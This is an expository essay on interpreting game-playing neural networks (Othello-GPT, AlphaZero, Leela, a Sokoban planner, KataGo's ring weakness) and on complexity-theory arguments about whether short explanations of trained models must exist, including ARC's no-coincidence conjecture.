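### A fully recorded chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used standard methods of neuroscience to try to recover a procedure they already knew from a nearly perfect record. They studied the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I. Other engineers had photographed the chip and built a simulation that reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors they had mapped and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used this simulation to start three video games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

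Engineering students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead to anything like this description.

They began by disabling transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while disabling any one of 1,565 others made no difference. Another 186 were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*. But these transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that have no special connection with any game.

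Other methods produced similarly misleading patterns. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last point drawn on the screen, but none of those that Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting it. The average activity of regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. When the researchers sorted transistors by their connections, they found several apparent types, although the chip physically has only one.

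Some of the findings were correct. One statistical test measured which regions help to predict others. It correctly indicated that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status signals and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but nobody could reconstruct the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating from them.

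Jonas and Kording raise several good objections to using the chip as a stand-in for a brain. Brains evolved, their cells are far more varied than transistors, and a typical neuron has many more inputs. The experiment was also a hard test of the methods. The simulation was too slow to play the games for long, so the researchers saw only what happened as each game started. A game also uses many of the chip's functions at once. If they had been able to run a program that only did addition, disabling transistors might well have revealed the adder. They also describe their use of the methods as naive and think newer techniques might do better.

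These objections limit what the study implies about neuroscience. They do less to weaken its evidence against the claim that a complete record is enough, because Jonas and Kording had such a record, could intervene wherever they liked, and still did not recover the procedure with the methods they used. The study does not support the view that some systems have no explanation, since the chip has an excellent one. Jonas and Kording needed better experiments and some idea of what to look for. They remark that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them.

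A trained network may not have parts as tidy as adders, because no engineer divided it into units with separate jobs. But a researcher studying a network that plays a board game has some idea of what to look for. To play well, the network probably needs to track which squares are occupied, whose pieces are on them and which moves are legal, and the researcher can check all of these against the board.

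## What has been found inside game-playing networks

In 2021 the AI researcher Daniel Filan proposed the challenge of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. The best publicly available program was KataGo, which plays better than any human. Filan said that anyone who met the challenge should be able to predict how the program would respond to a new strategy without running it. His example was mimic Go, in which a player copies each of the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. They should also be able to write a new program that plays just like the original, without copying numbers from it.

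Many readers doubted anyone could succeed. One suggested that much of the program's knowledge might be something like a weighted sum of 20,000 features of the board, possibly with no shorter way to write the weights. Others thought no single person could hold so much knowledge at once, but that a system might answer any particular question about it. Several asked what it means for a program to know something, and Filan replied that finding a good definition was part of the task.

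His prediction and rewriting tests are useful even without that definition, because anyone can check the results against the original program. Most researchers have started with networks that are easier to study than KataGo.

### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

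In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square. Nobody gave it the rules or any information about a board. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of just 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

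Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which use only weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about more than 20% of squares. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about only 1.7% at Othello-GPT's best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time on a network with random weights, so the low error rate came mostly from what Othello-GPT had learned.

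The linear probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to detect whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

The two-unit network from the first section helps explain the difference. A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move or it is White's turn, but not both. No weighted sum can compute whether exactly one of two things is true, so a linear probe can find "mine" easily and still fail to find "black". Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against assuming that a network uses the categories that seem natural to people.

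A probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it, so both teams also changed the network's activations. Suppose Black is about to move, and a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black disc. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If a researcher changes the activations so that the probe reads the white disc as black, the move no longer traps a disc in that row. A network that uses this board information should then stop predicting the move, unless it traps discs along another line.

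In 1,000 positions, Li and colleagues changed the network's activations to represent an altered board. Each time, they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. They then tried 1,000 altered boards that could never arise in a legal game, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially good evidence, because correlations memorised from real games would be unlikely to give the right answers for impossible boards.

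Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding the pattern for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing one left 0.02.

The Othello-GPT result also holds for other language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama and Qwen. They recovered the board from the models with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned very similar features.

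### From the board to the moves

Finding the board inside Othello-GPT does not explain how the network computes it. A person would start with the opening position and update it after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it would need a layer for each move. The network has eight layers, and a game can last 60 moves.

OthelloGPT seems to rely partly on a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If a player has just moved on square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one unit pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

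Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict the unit's activation using at most four questions about the board. In one late layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 units. When the researchers replaced well-predicted units with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those units instead made its predictions much less accurate.

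These trees are readable, but there are a lot of them. The rule for legal moves takes one sentence, but a list of every straight line that could make a move legal, compiled separately for each square, would have 960 entries. Othello-GPT has many units that respond to particular lines on particular squares, so in this respect it is more like the list. A researcher can understand each entry, but the explanation of the network is much longer than that of the game.

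This explanation is also incomplete. Singh and colleagues disabled the units that responded to one line and checked whether the network stopped predicting the move that the line made legal. Outside the central 16 squares, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, about ten times as often as when a different line made the move legal. So the units do what the trees describe, but in most cases the move kept more of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

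Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe can read the whole board correctly. It may be using shortcuts, since few squares are empty by then and those that remain are more likely to be legal moves. But changing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, so it seems to use that representation as well.

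Othello-GPT learned which moves are legal, not which are good. Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games and measured how much each square affected its choice of move. The squares that made the move legal mattered, as before, but so did many others. Good play depends on the whole position, and there is no known one-sentence rule for it.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, learned chess only by playing against itself, so any human chess concepts in its network cannot have come from human games.

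In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for chess concepts in the network. They defined each concept as a calculation from the board, such as whether a player has both bishops or how safe the king is. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores positions using rules people wrote, and the team programmed another 116. They trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of its training.

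They scored the numerical concepts by r², which is 1 if the probe is always right and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. Many concepts were hard to detect until about step 32,000 of a million training steps, and then rapidly became easier. In a longer 2021 version of the paper, McGrath and colleagues report an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's overall score, after ten layers and from step 64,000 onwards. An r² of 0.75 means the typical error is half that of always guessing the average. A second training run gave similar results.

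Early in training, AlphaZero's estimate of who was winning depended mainly on the value of the pieces. King safety and piece mobility became important later, as they often do for human beginners.

In 12 positions, the probe mistakenly gave White a much better score than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can leave out such a capture because its search will find it, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes some immediate captures into account before any search begins.

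The probes found little trace of other concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies a concept, and they did not intervene in the network to find out what it used. They examined the network without the search that AlphaZero uses in real games, and call their results "far from a complete understanding" of the system.

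Researchers have probed Go networks in a similar way and found that the activations help predict which Go terms human commentators will use. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) cautions that a model whose activations reveal a concept may still fail to apply it in its moves.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes like these can find only concepts that people already have. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that human players lack, and gave AlphaGo's move 37 as an example of such knowledge.

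For a given position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and some that it rejected. They then looked for a weighted sum of activations that was higher throughout the preferred line than in the rejected ones, using as few units as possible. If AlphaZero preferred a line because it made the pieces more active, for example, the sum might measure activity, though the method does not require anyone to know what the sum measures.

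Most such sums would be useless to a student, so the team kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI system improve at similar positions, and only if it used patterns of activation more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack the black king, and most strong players would attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to recover, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that any such label oversimplifies it.

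Four of the world's best grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part in a test of whether people could learn these concepts. They first tried to solve positions by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to examples of the same concepts, and then tried new positions. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

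This is good evidence that people can learn a concept that has no name, at least if they are experts and see enough examples. It weakens the argument that networks must be opaque because their concepts have no human counterparts. But it is weak evidence of how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters selected the teachable ones.

The study had only four participants and relied on a before-and-after comparison, which also makes it hard to tell exactly what they learned. They may have acquired the particular concepts or a general lesson, such as to consider quiet moves that look wrong. Practice with unusual positions might also have helped. Matching AlphaZero is not quite the same as playing better against people. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero evaluates positions as if both sides will play perfectly, which a human opponent won't do.

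### Looking ahead without a search

Chess programs normally look ahead by running a search that a programmer wrote. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), asked whether a network can learn to look ahead inside a single calculation. They studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with the search switched off.

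This network keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time. Suppose the best line is a knight move, a reply, and then checkmate by the queen on h7. Disrupting the activations for h7 should make the knight move less likely if the network takes the checkmate into account, but should have little effect if it chooses the move only because it resembles good moves from training.

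Jenner and colleagues found the second pattern. Disrupting the square where a later move would land had an unusually large effect on the first move. They also found connections in the network that pass information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones, and blocking just one of them made the correct move much less likely. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

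Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games. They also say that they do not know the exact algorithm and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that Leela's network processes more than one possible line of play. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but how far ahead varied greatly with the position.

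Looking ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network seems to solve in its middle layers but then "forgets", ending with a wrong move. When the study repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead still worked, but learned preferences for other moves overrode it. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would therefore mispredict its move here.

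Researchers are also identifying smaller parts of chess networks. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions a component that suppresses aimless knight moves in Maia-3, a network with 5 million weights.

### A planning procedure in Sokoban

The most detailed account of how a trained network plans comes from studies of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Researchers have focused on a recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one time step to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in search algorithm. But when researchers made it wait at the start by showing it the first position ten times, its success rate rose by 4.7%.

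*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that linear probes could read the network's future moves from its activations, and that changing those activations changed what it did next. The network also walked in circles before difficult parts of a puzzle, which gave it more time to calculate. The researchers then used these findings to modify the network so it could solve puzzles larger than the 10 × 10 boards it was built for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found plans in a network of this kind, and confirmed through interventions that they affect its moves.

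*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) explains how the network builds these plans. Some groups of units, called path channels, form maps of the board. Each channel stands for one direction, and a high activation at a square means the network will push a box in that direction when the box gets there.

For example, if a box is on the first square of a five-square corridor and its target is on the fifth, the channel for "right" becomes active at the first square. The weights then spread activation forwards from there to the second square, and backwards from the target to the fourth square and then the third. When the two ends meet, the channel contains a complete plan for the box. If the path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.

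This is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, with steps that a programmer could write down, and the researchers found those steps in the network's weights as well as in its behaviour. They still call their reverse-engineering partial. Their description covers how the network represents, extends and abandons routes, but it does not account for every unit or predict every choice between competing plans. Sokoban may also be a favourable case, because plans are paths on a grid and the network's units are arranged in the same grid.

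### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

By 2022 Go players had been studying with the program KataGo for years. Wang and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the new program.

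In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's best strategy is to build a small group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then gradually surround the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and loses all of it at once.

The strategy could still win when KataGo's search was increased to 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs. The weakness is easy to describe and exploit, but nobody had discovered it by studying how KataGo played.

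KataGo's developer added positions of this type to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained attacker still beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more positions, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Both attackers used new kinds of ring that human players would find easy to handle. The extra training made the attacks less successful, but the network had apparently not learned a general rule about rings.

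The cause is still uncertain. One possible explanation is that KataGo's layers combine information only from nearby points, so a count of the empty points around a group has to travel from stone to stone. In a ring, the same empty point could be counted from both directions, making the group look safer than it is. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* compares KataGo's activations for groups with and without rings, but the comparison does not fully explain the error. The later study also found the vulnerability in a different type of network that can combine information from distant points directly, which counts against this explanation.

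*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* cites earlier work on language models trained to play Go and comment on their choices. That work found that a good move could come with an inaccurate explanation, so asking a program to explain its moves may not be a substitute for examining its weights.

### How close researchers are to passing Filan's tests

Nobody has passed the prediction test for a top Go program. Wang and colleagues discovered how KataGo responds to rings by running it in a very large number of games, a step Filan wanted to make unnecessary. People can now predict that KataGo will often misjudge a surrounded ring, but they learned this from games it lost.

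The Othello researchers came closer to meeting Filan's condition. They could say in advance how Othello-GPT's predictions would change on an altered board, even an impossible one. The Sokoban probes also predict moves, but only after the network has started calculating, so they would not meet the condition. They could still be useful for other purposes, because they let researchers read a plan before the network carries it out.

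For the rewriting test, a program that followed the rules of Othello would agree with Othello-GPT almost every time, but someone could write it without knowing anything about the network. Singh and colleagues made a better attempt by replacing some of the network's units with readable trees, though they kept the original numbers for the rest.

The Sokoban network is probably the closest to passing, because researchers have described its method well enough for somebody to program it from scratch. That program might solve many of the same puzzles, but it would not always make the same moves, because the description lacks some details. For AlphaZero, Leela and KataGo, researchers have a list of concepts, some evidence of look-ahead and a known weakness. That is not nearly enough to write a program that plays like any of them.

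All these networks contain parts that people can understand, including some that nobody had a name for. This is evidence against the idea that training produces only an unreadable mess. But researchers have mostly found what they knew how to look for, and the unexplained parts could resemble the sum of 20,000 features that Filan's reader imagined.

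## Whether a short explanation must exist

The rest of KataGo may have no short explanation for researchers to find. Mathematicians can define exactly how short a description can be, and people on both sides of the debate cite their theorems. Most of these theorems prove less about trained networks than they seem to.

### Strings without a short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of binary digits (bits) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, because a program written in one language can run in another with an interpreter of fixed length attached.

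Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. A program is also a string of bits, so the number of programs at least 20 bits shorter than n is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 524,288 (2¹⁹) can be shortened by 20 bits or more. A record of a thousand coin tosses therefore almost certainly has no short description.

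For a particular long string, however, nobody can prove this. Suppose that the usual axioms of mathematics allowed a proof that some string has a complexity above a million bits. A short program could go through all possible proofs one by one, stop at the first that established this for any string, and print that string. But then a short program would have printed a string that supposedly has none. As Gregory Chaitin showed, consistent axioms cannot allow such a proof. So even if some network's weights have no description under a million bits, sceptics could never prove it from these axioms. (They could prove it for a more limited kind of description, such as a decision tree with at most 100 questions, because a tree always finishes and there are finitely many to check.)

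Trained weights are also not typical strings. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which the Alignment Research Center (a group that works on AI safety theory) had published by June 2026, gives AlphaZero as an example. The rules of some board games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of AlphaZero's weights, so a fairly short program could print them by repeating the training. For a language model, the program would also have to contain the training text, which may be longer than the weights.

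A program that prints AlphaZero's weights does not explain AlphaZero's moves, and neither would a complete log of AlphaGo's training. Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long a program runs or whether anyone can follow it.

A string with high complexity may still be easy to explain, because an explanation can leave out detail. For example, a million-bit string could be made of pairs, each 00 or 11 depending on a coin toss. Its complexity is about 500,000 bits, but "every bit appears twice, and the rest is random" describes its structure. Mathematicians call the length of the structural part of a string's description, excluding the random detail, its sophistication.

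A network's weights can contain a lot of irrelevant detail. In the two-unit network from the first section, rescaling a hidden unit by a random number with a million digits would make the weights extremely complex, but the network would still detect "exactly one of two".

### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring what a model computes instead of its weights. For a model f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as f on every input. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. By the complexity gap theorem, if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, g and f must differ on at least one input.

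If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

But the theorem guarantees only that a shorter description makes at least one error. Suppose a bank's model uses 300 yes-or-no facts about each customer and follows a one-line rule for every possible combination except one, which its developer picked by tossing a coin 300 times. An exact description must identify the exception, which takes about 300 extra bits. The one-line rule alone is shorter and is wrong about only one of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

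No customer would submit that file by accident, so the rule is an excellent explanation for most purposes. But if the exception is a secret password that gets any loan approved, the bank needs to know about it. The theorem applies equally in both cases, so we cannot use it to judge whether the error matters.

Rao also claims that any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This claim fails if some inputs never occur. For example, if nobody can submit the exceptional file, the one-line rule has an average error of zero.

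A result about random functions comes closer to showing that some models have no useful explanation. Suppose a coin toss decides the correct answer for each of 2ⁿ possible inputs. Rao claims that, for almost any such function, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This claim is too strong, because a table that stores 60% of the answers and gives 0 for the rest is wrong on only about 20% of inputs.

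Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the table has 1,048,576 answers, and an explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits will almost certainly be wrong on a quarter of them. But a network could not learn such a function from examples, because the answers in those examples would not help it predict the others.

Rao also argues that explanations grow exponentially longer as the number of inputs increases, even for functions that change gradually. One can describe such a function by dividing the range of each input into ten parts and listing an output for every combination, which takes 10¹⁰⁰ entries for 100 inputs. A shorter description may be enough, since the average of 100 numbers also changes gradually and takes one line to describe. Rao's lower limit on the length of an explanation grows only in proportion to the number of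 inputs.

Rao concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The gap theorem does not rule out a short explanation that is right in nearly all real cases, so a regulator could accept Rao's conclusion and still demand one. Rao also shows that explaining a model's behaviour in one region of its inputs can be much simpler than explaining the whole model, and methods like LIME rely on this.

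The gap theorem, which Cheng cites, does not support Cheng's stronger claim about valuable abilities. The theorem does not show which inputs a short explanation gets wrong, so they could be the least valuable ones.

### Why powerful predictors are complex

Wyeth's argument in *Glass box learners want to be black box* depends partly on a theorem about programs that predict sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers a predictor that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next bit. It learns the sequence if its guesses are always right from some point on. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

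The proof constructs a sequence by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat, the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … makes it wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple.

For any predictor, a program can generate the defeating sequence by running the predictor and reversing its guesses. The program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 1,000 bits or less.

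Even so, a powerful predictor need not be hard to understand. Legg describes one with close to the minimum complexity, nearly all of it in a single stored number, the count of programs of up to n bits that go on writing forever. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many have written more bits than the sequence so far contains. It then finds one whose output matches the sequence and copies its next bit. The number is long and nobody could calculate it in general, but the method takes only a few sentences to explain.

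The theorem also depends on sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, writes the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for a limited time and uses the first whose output matches them. It would be far too slow to use, but it shows that a simple program can predict realistic sequences if time and data are unlimited.

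Language models have to learn from limited text and answer quickly, so they may need to be complex for other reasons. Legg notes that a version of the theorem holds if complexity takes running time into account. But by that measure, a predictor with a short program might count as complex because it is slow.

Legg also proved that, from any consistent set of axioms, people can prove that a given predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n only if n is below some limit. He puts this limit at roughly 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms. The proof uses the same kind of search as Chaitin's. The result limits what people can prove about universal prediction, but explaining how a network plays chess does not require such a proof.

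### Questions that are answerable but too expensive

Rice's theorem also seems to rule out understanding programs in general. By the theorem, no single method can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print "yes". To find out whether some other program stops, we could write a new program that runs it with its output hidden and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if the original program stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

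Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed network with a limited input. The network finishes after a known number of steps, and its inputs have a limited number of digits, so one could in principle try every input. A language model that can write to unlimited external storage is closer to the programs the theorem covers. Even for such a model, the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program, and people can still prove things about particular programs.

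For a fixed network, the problem is cost. With inputs of 0 or 1 and the rule r that turns negative totals into zero, a network can carry out the basic operations of logic:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| Both are 1 | r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| At least one is 1 | 1 − r(1 − x₁ − x₂) |
| Reverse | 1 − x₁ |

Anyone can combine these to turn a logical formula into a network of about the same size. Checking whether any input makes the network output 1 is then the same as checking whether the formula can be true, which computer scientists call the satisfiability problem. No known method always solves it in a reasonable time, and most experts think none exists.

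If some input makes the network output 1, a person can prove it by showing that input, but there may be no short proof that no such input exists. Verifying that a network never does something is therefore hard in general, even for someone who knows every weight.

Finding circuits is also hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied searches such as finding the smallest group of units that can produce a network's output without the others. A network of 1,000 units contains about 2.6 × 10²³ different groups of ten. They proved that many of these searches are intractable, and that accepting an approximate answer often does not help.

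Some less demanding searches are quick. To find a circuit for one particular output, a researcher can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The remaining circuit still produces the output and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal because it may not be the smallest.

These worst-case results imply that probably no method is fast enough for every network, but the difficult networks may be artificial, such as one built from a difficult logical formula. Engineers regularly solve large satisfiability problems with programs that would be far too slow in the worst case. Researchers have also written compact proofs about some very small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that some automatically discovered circuits matched a proven lower limit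 on size.

However, ordinary training is not designed to make networks easy to analyse, so researchers can't assume that trained networks are easy cases either. Cryptographic constructions show that, under widely accepted assumptions, someone can hide certain properties of a program from any efficient inspector, even one who has the complete code.

Hardness results also concern how hard it is to find an explanation, not whether one exists or whether anyone would understand it. In *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines that a fast method for satisfiability exists. People could use it to find the smallest circuit of logic gates for planning a salesman's route, and still have no idea why the circuit worked. Ryan Williams replied that they could also find the shortest proof that the circuit worked, along with proofs of other facts about it. People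 might not understand the proofs, but software could check them. An explanation could then justify trusting a system without helping anyone understand it.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that supports a more optimistic view: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π, but if 3 made up 11% of the digits, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

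Eric Neyman set out a precise version in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which are fixed arrangements of logic gates where different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

The conjecture is that there exists a checking algorithm V, which receives a reversible circuit C and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time, and meets two conditions:

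- For every C with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice exists.

Polynomial means no more than some fixed power of the size, such as its square.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 20, so that each string has 60 bits. There are 2⁴⁰ inputs that end in 20 zeros, or about a trillion. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each of their outputs has a chance of about one in 2²⁰, or one in a million, of ending in 20 zeros. About a million of them should do so. The probability that none does is roughly

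(1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2⁴⁰) ≈ e^(−2²⁰) ≈ 10^(−455,000)

There are too few possible circuits to make up for this. Neyman suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. With n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so we would not expect even one to have P by chance.

Some circuits do have P. If a circuit flips every bit, any input that ends in 20 zeros gives an output that ends in 20 ones. That sentence is the kind of explanation Neyman has in mind. The conjecture implies that every circuit with P has some advice that V can use to tell it apart from most random circuits.

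V cannot rely on testing a few inputs. In a random circuit, only about one in 2ⁿ of the relevant inputs violates P, so when n is large, such a test would almost never find a violation. An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that output 1 on every input, failed partly because a checker could meet its requirements by sampling inputs.

V also doesn't have to prove that P holds. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ of the scrambled part's inputs end in n zeros, so the chance that none of them maps to an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept the circuits of this type that have P, and may also accept those that don't. The advice only has to describe a structure that makes P plausible.

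The 99% in the second condition allows for this. If V had to reject every circuit without P, the advice would amount to a short proof that no input violates the property. If all these circuits had such proofs, then every true claim that a logical formula can never be satisfied would have a short proof too, which most computer scientists and the Center doubt.

### What the conjecture would mean for neural networks

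The Center is interested in the conjecture because of a comparison with trained networks. A trained language model predicts its training text far better than a network with random weights, and the Center believes that such a surprising success must have a structural explanation, even if no one has found it yet.

A rough calculation supports the first part of this. Suppose a model has 10 billion 16-bit weights, and so at most 2^(160 billion) possible versions. It learns from a trillion fragments of text, and on a geometric average it gives the correct fragment 32 times the probability that blind guessing would. If the text were random, the chance that a given version would do this well would be at most one in 2^(5 trillion), which is far too small for any version to succeed by luck. So real text must contain regularities that the model has captured, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi argued.

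But the explanation might be enormous. A polynomial limit on its length would allow a network with a billion weights to have an explanation with a billion billion parts. Neyman thinks advice not much longer than the circuit would probably be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could read. In the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, he accepts that an explanation of a language model would have to include many of the facts the model has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

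The Center wants software to use these explanations for tasks such as estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic, and it does not require people to understand them. The conjecture could therefore be true even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi's principle of explanatory optimism is false.

One commenter objected that most true mathematical statements have no explanation beyond a direct check, and cited Wolfram's work on computational irreducibility. A cellular automaton, for example, may stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. Neyman replied that the principle does not cover such cases. If there are about a thousand possibilities and each has a 1% chance of showing some pattern, about ten will show it, and those ten need no explanation.

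This reply also applies to Wolfram's automaton that died out after 40 steps. Its rule assigns one of three colours to each of 27 cases, which allows about 7.6 trillion rules, so it is not surprising that a search found some that worked. An automaton can therefore lack an explanation without being a counterexample to the principle.

### Evidence for the conjecture

The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023, and by the time Neyman published it, nobody there had worked on it directly for a while. He wrote in the comments that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. The Center had generated small reversible circuits with property P and could easily see why they had it, but this may not be true of large circuits.

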